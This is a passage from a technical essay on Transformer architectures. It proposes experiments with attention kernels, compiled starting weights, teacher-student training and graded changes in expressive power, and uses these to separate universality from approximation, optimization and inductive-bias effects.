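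Scale matters even more if the kernel has no normalization. For 1,024 tokens, the Frobenius norm of a softmax attention matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most 32, but it would be 1,024 if every entry were 1. *Rethinking Attention* (2024) attributes softmax's success partly to its control of this norm, and reports that polynomial replacements with a similar effect did as well or better on several tasks, mostly with images. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that ReLU attention matched or came close to softmax on images when the scores were divided by the sequence length. A kernel that fails without such a correction may fail only because its scale is wrong.

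Using the same training settings for every kernel can favor softmax, because the settings usually come from work on softmax. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) reports a higher loss for its alternative than for softmax under identical data and optimization settings, but the alternative had 64 heads and the softmax model had 16. The difference in loss could be due to the kernel, the number of heads or the settings.

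Even the way a computer evaluates the attention formula can affect training. Zimerman and colleagues compared softmax with a power kernel in a 32-layer model. Dividing each row of scores by its largest absolute value before taking the power leaves the attention shares essentially unchanged but avoids very large and very small numbers. This closed about a third of the gap between the two, so at least that third came from training problems and not from what the kernel can represent.

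*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) is a better example for the comparison to follow. It tuned the settings and compared two kinds of attention at four model widths. Both used 64 entries per head, but the new version devoted more of them to comparing nearby tokens than distant ones. The new version had a lower loss at every width. This is good evidence that a preference for nearby tokens helps, and that preference has nothing to do with universality. A new kernel could also do better because of a similar built-in preference.

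### Starting from a solution

If a Transformer fails to learn a task, an experimenter can write a solution into its weights, then train it and see how training affects the solution. Researchers call such weights compiled because producing them from an algorithm resembles compiling a program into machine code. The architecture, data and number of training steps stay fixed, and only the starting weights vary.

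Yang and colleagues provide many of the necessary parts. Their feed-forward constructions compute minima, maxima and any function of a fixed number of bits exactly, but only approximate sudden jumps. They also show how to protect stored values from layer normalization. If (1, −1) stands for false and (−1, 1) for true, the two pairs have the same mean and variance, so normalization doesn't destroy the difference.

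A compiled solution can also fit inside a much larger network. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues set some blocks of weights to zero so that the rest of the network can't interfere with the program. By their formula, embedding a program of width 20 in a seven-layer network of width 512 fixes about 369,000 of its roughly 11 million weights. The others can stay random, so the starting point looks more like an ordinary one.

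Parity of eight bits would be a good first task, because the small Transformers in the seven-theory comparison didn't learn it even though a simple solution exists. The table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

| What happens during training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The compiled network stays correct, and random starts fail | Training doesn't find a solution that the network can represent |
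| The compiled network gets worse | The solution is unstable under this training method |
| The compiled network recovers after small random changes to its weights, but not after larger ones | Training can find the solution only from nearby |

Universality doesn't predict any of these outcomes, but the first would show directly that expressive power wasn't the obstacle. If nobody manages to compile a solution at a given size, that is weak evidence that none exists, since a cleverer construction may work.

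The main confound is that compiled weights already implement the algorithm. They may also differ from random weights in size and spread, which alone can affect training. Shuffling the compiled weights within each matrix would provide a third starting point that keeps the same size and spread but destroys the algorithm.

*Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (2023) shows why this control matters. A small vision Transformer reached 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when it started from standard random weights, and 81.7% when its starting weights were selected from a larger, trained model. Accuracy was still 77.4% when the selection didn't keep matching units together across the network, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on keeping the trained units correctly connected.

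Other experiments confirm that starting points matter without using compiled weights. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) reports training VGG16, an image network, from two different kinds of random starting weights. Both runs fitted all the training images, but one classified 88.2% of new images correctly and the other 71.6%. Since the architecture was the same and both runs fitted the data, the difference came from inductive bias.

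Starting from a solution to an easier problem can also help. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) trained a three-layer Transformer to predict the output of a random number generator with an 18-bit internal state. Starting from a model that had learned a 16-bit version shortened the period without progress and sped up training, with runs of 100,000 steps compared with 400,000 from scratch. The token vectors were useful almost at once, so the later layers could start adapting immediately. A compiled start could test this more precisely by supplying only the token vectors, or only one layer, with the rest learned in training.

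### Learning from a known teacher

Nobody knows the best possible predictor for natural text, so the three parts of a model's error are hard to separate. A teacher-student experiment solves this by training one network, the student, on data produced by another, the teacher, whose weights are known. The experimenter can then vary the student's size, the number of examples and the training effort independently.

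Suppose the teacher's outputs contain no noise, so the lowest possible error is zero. The students have the same architecture and depth as the teacher but different widths. In the table, "more effort" means training longer, restarting several times, and keeping the run that fits the training data best. The numbers are invented.

| Student's width | 100,000 examples, ordinary training | 100,000 examples, more effort | Unlimited examples, more effort |
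|---|---|---|---|
| Half the teacher's | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Same as the teacher's | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Four times the teacher's | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

For the narrowest student, extra effort removes 0.06, which is optimization error, and unlimited examples remove another 0.09, which is estimation error. The remaining 0.05 may include both approximation error and optimization error that the extra effort didn't remove. The student in the next row is as wide as the teacher and can copy it exactly, so its approximation error is zero and its remaining 0.04 must come from training. The narrowest student may have a similar amount of optimization error left.

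According to this breakdown, at most half of the fall from 0.20 to 0.10 in the ordinary training results could come from greater expressive power. Without the breakdown, readers might credit the whole fall to expressive power. The breakdown is only an estimate because the errors interact. For instance, longer training can make a model worse on new data, which would appear as a negative optimization error.

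To test universality, the experiment needs several kinds of teacher, such as a Transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, and students of each kind. If all the student families are universal for the functions in question, their approximation error should approach zero for every teacher as the students get larger. If the approximation rate matters, the error should fall faster for some teacher-student pairs than for others. If training matters most, the differences between pairs should shrink when more effort goes into training the students, or when they get help like that of the guide networks.

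The choice of teacher is the main confound, since a Transformer teacher will probably favour Transformer students, and a random teacher may produce functions that are nothing like language. A trained language model would be a more realistic teacher. It can generate as much text as the experiment needs, and its probabilities are known, so we can calculate the lowest loss a student could reach. Knowing this irreducible loss would remove the uncertainty that made Merrill and colleagues' fits hard to interpret. But the text would still have the teacher's quirks, and might be easier to learn than human writing.

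Existing work covers parts of this design. Wang and colleagues tested their layer-by-layer training on eight surfaces with known formulas, and it helped far less with some of them than with the fading ripples. On a surface with a narrow band of stripes, it reduced the mean squared error only from 0.0010 to 0.0009. Optimization error therefore depends strongly on the target, so using a single teacher could give a misleading estimate.

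A teacher-student experiment could also test Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' bound for students that are wider than their teachers. If ordinary training behaves like their idealized learner, a student with twice the width should need at most about twice as many examples.

### Raising expressive power step by step

Removing the negative eigenvalues from Merrill and colleagues' hybrids was an all-or-nothing change. A gradual change could also show how much of an ability is used in language modelling, and whether the benefit stops at some point.

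In Gated DeltaNet, the coefficient $2\beta_t$ determines how an update changes the difference between two stored numbers. Let $c$ be the largest value it can take. With $c = 2$, the network can swap 3 and 7 exactly. With $c = 1.5$, the closest it gets in one update is 6 and 4, which has the right order but only half the difference. After ten swaps, less than 0.1% of the original difference is left. With $c = 1.9$, about 35% is left after ten swaps and 0.5% after fifty. So $c$ should control how many swaps the network can track, unless later layers amplify the small differences that remain.

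Synthetic tasks would first measure how many swaps each version can track. Language models with the same values of $c$ would then show whether that ability matters. If ordinary text requires tracking about ten swaps, the loss should fall until the network can track that many, then level off. If this state tracking doesn't matter, the loss should stay flat while the synthetic scores rise. None of these changes has to remove universality from the whole family, so universality doesn't predict a difference.

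Another gradual change would be to remove the activation function from a growing share of a Transformer's feed-forward layers. In GPT-2, these layers contain about two thirds of each Transformer layer's parameters. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) examines how much language models need the activation functions. Softmax attention can be universal on its own, so the family could remain universal even with all of them removed. If it does, a steady rise in the loss would point to the approximation rate or to training as the cause.

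Before training the models, the researchers should register which synthetic tasks they expect each version to solve, whether they expect its language loss to fall, and how small a difference they would treat as no difference. The seven-theory comparison derived predictions for synthetic tasks, but not for language modelling. Registering both kinds of prediction would make it harder to explain an unexpected result by adding an assumption afterwards.

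These experiments would also need enough training runs to detect small differences. At 1 billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues' hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues differed by only 0.002 bits per byte. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.003 (an invented figure), an experiment would need about 36 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That many runs would be affordable only with much smaller models, and their results might not hold for larger ones.

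The main confound is that a change in expressive power can also make a model easier or harder to train. Experiments can check for this by including short sequences that every version can certainly handle. If the versions learn these at different speeds, some of the difference in language loss may come from training rather than from what the models can represent.

### What the results would mean

Some of these experiments would be informative whatever their results, but others, including several that people often cite as evidence, would not distinguish between the explanations.

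| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| On text, a shallow polynomial family levels off above its universal twin, although both train reliably | Language requires some functions outside the polynomial family, which supports the precondition claim |
| The twins' losses stay together as both get wider | Universality makes no detectable difference at those sizes |
| The loss changes smoothly as $a$ approaches 1 | What matters is how well a network of that size can approximate the task, not universality |
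| The quadratic kernel catches up as its head dimension grows | A difference in approximation rate |
| A two-entry exponential head beats larger quadratic heads at finding tokens | The ability to focus matters more than the universality of the head |
| A compiled solution survives training, while random and shuffled starts fail | Optimization is the obstacle |
| Shuffled and compiled starts do equally well | The size and spread of the starting weights matter, not the algorithm |
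| Small students keep a large error despite unlimited data and thorough training, but larger ones don't | Approximation error matters at small sizes |
| Students with equal approximation error need very different numbers of examples | Inductive bias matters |
| Language loss improves with an ability up to the level registered in advance | That specific ability helps, though universality may not |
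| Synthetic scores improve, but language loss doesn't | The ability matters little for language at that size |
| One architecture beats another on one benchmark | Nothing about universality, since data, tuning, speed or any of the three errors could be responsible |
| One finite Transformer fits one continuous function closely | Nothing about universality, since many non-universal families could do the same |
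| Someone proves that another architecture is universal | Nothing about how well it will perform |
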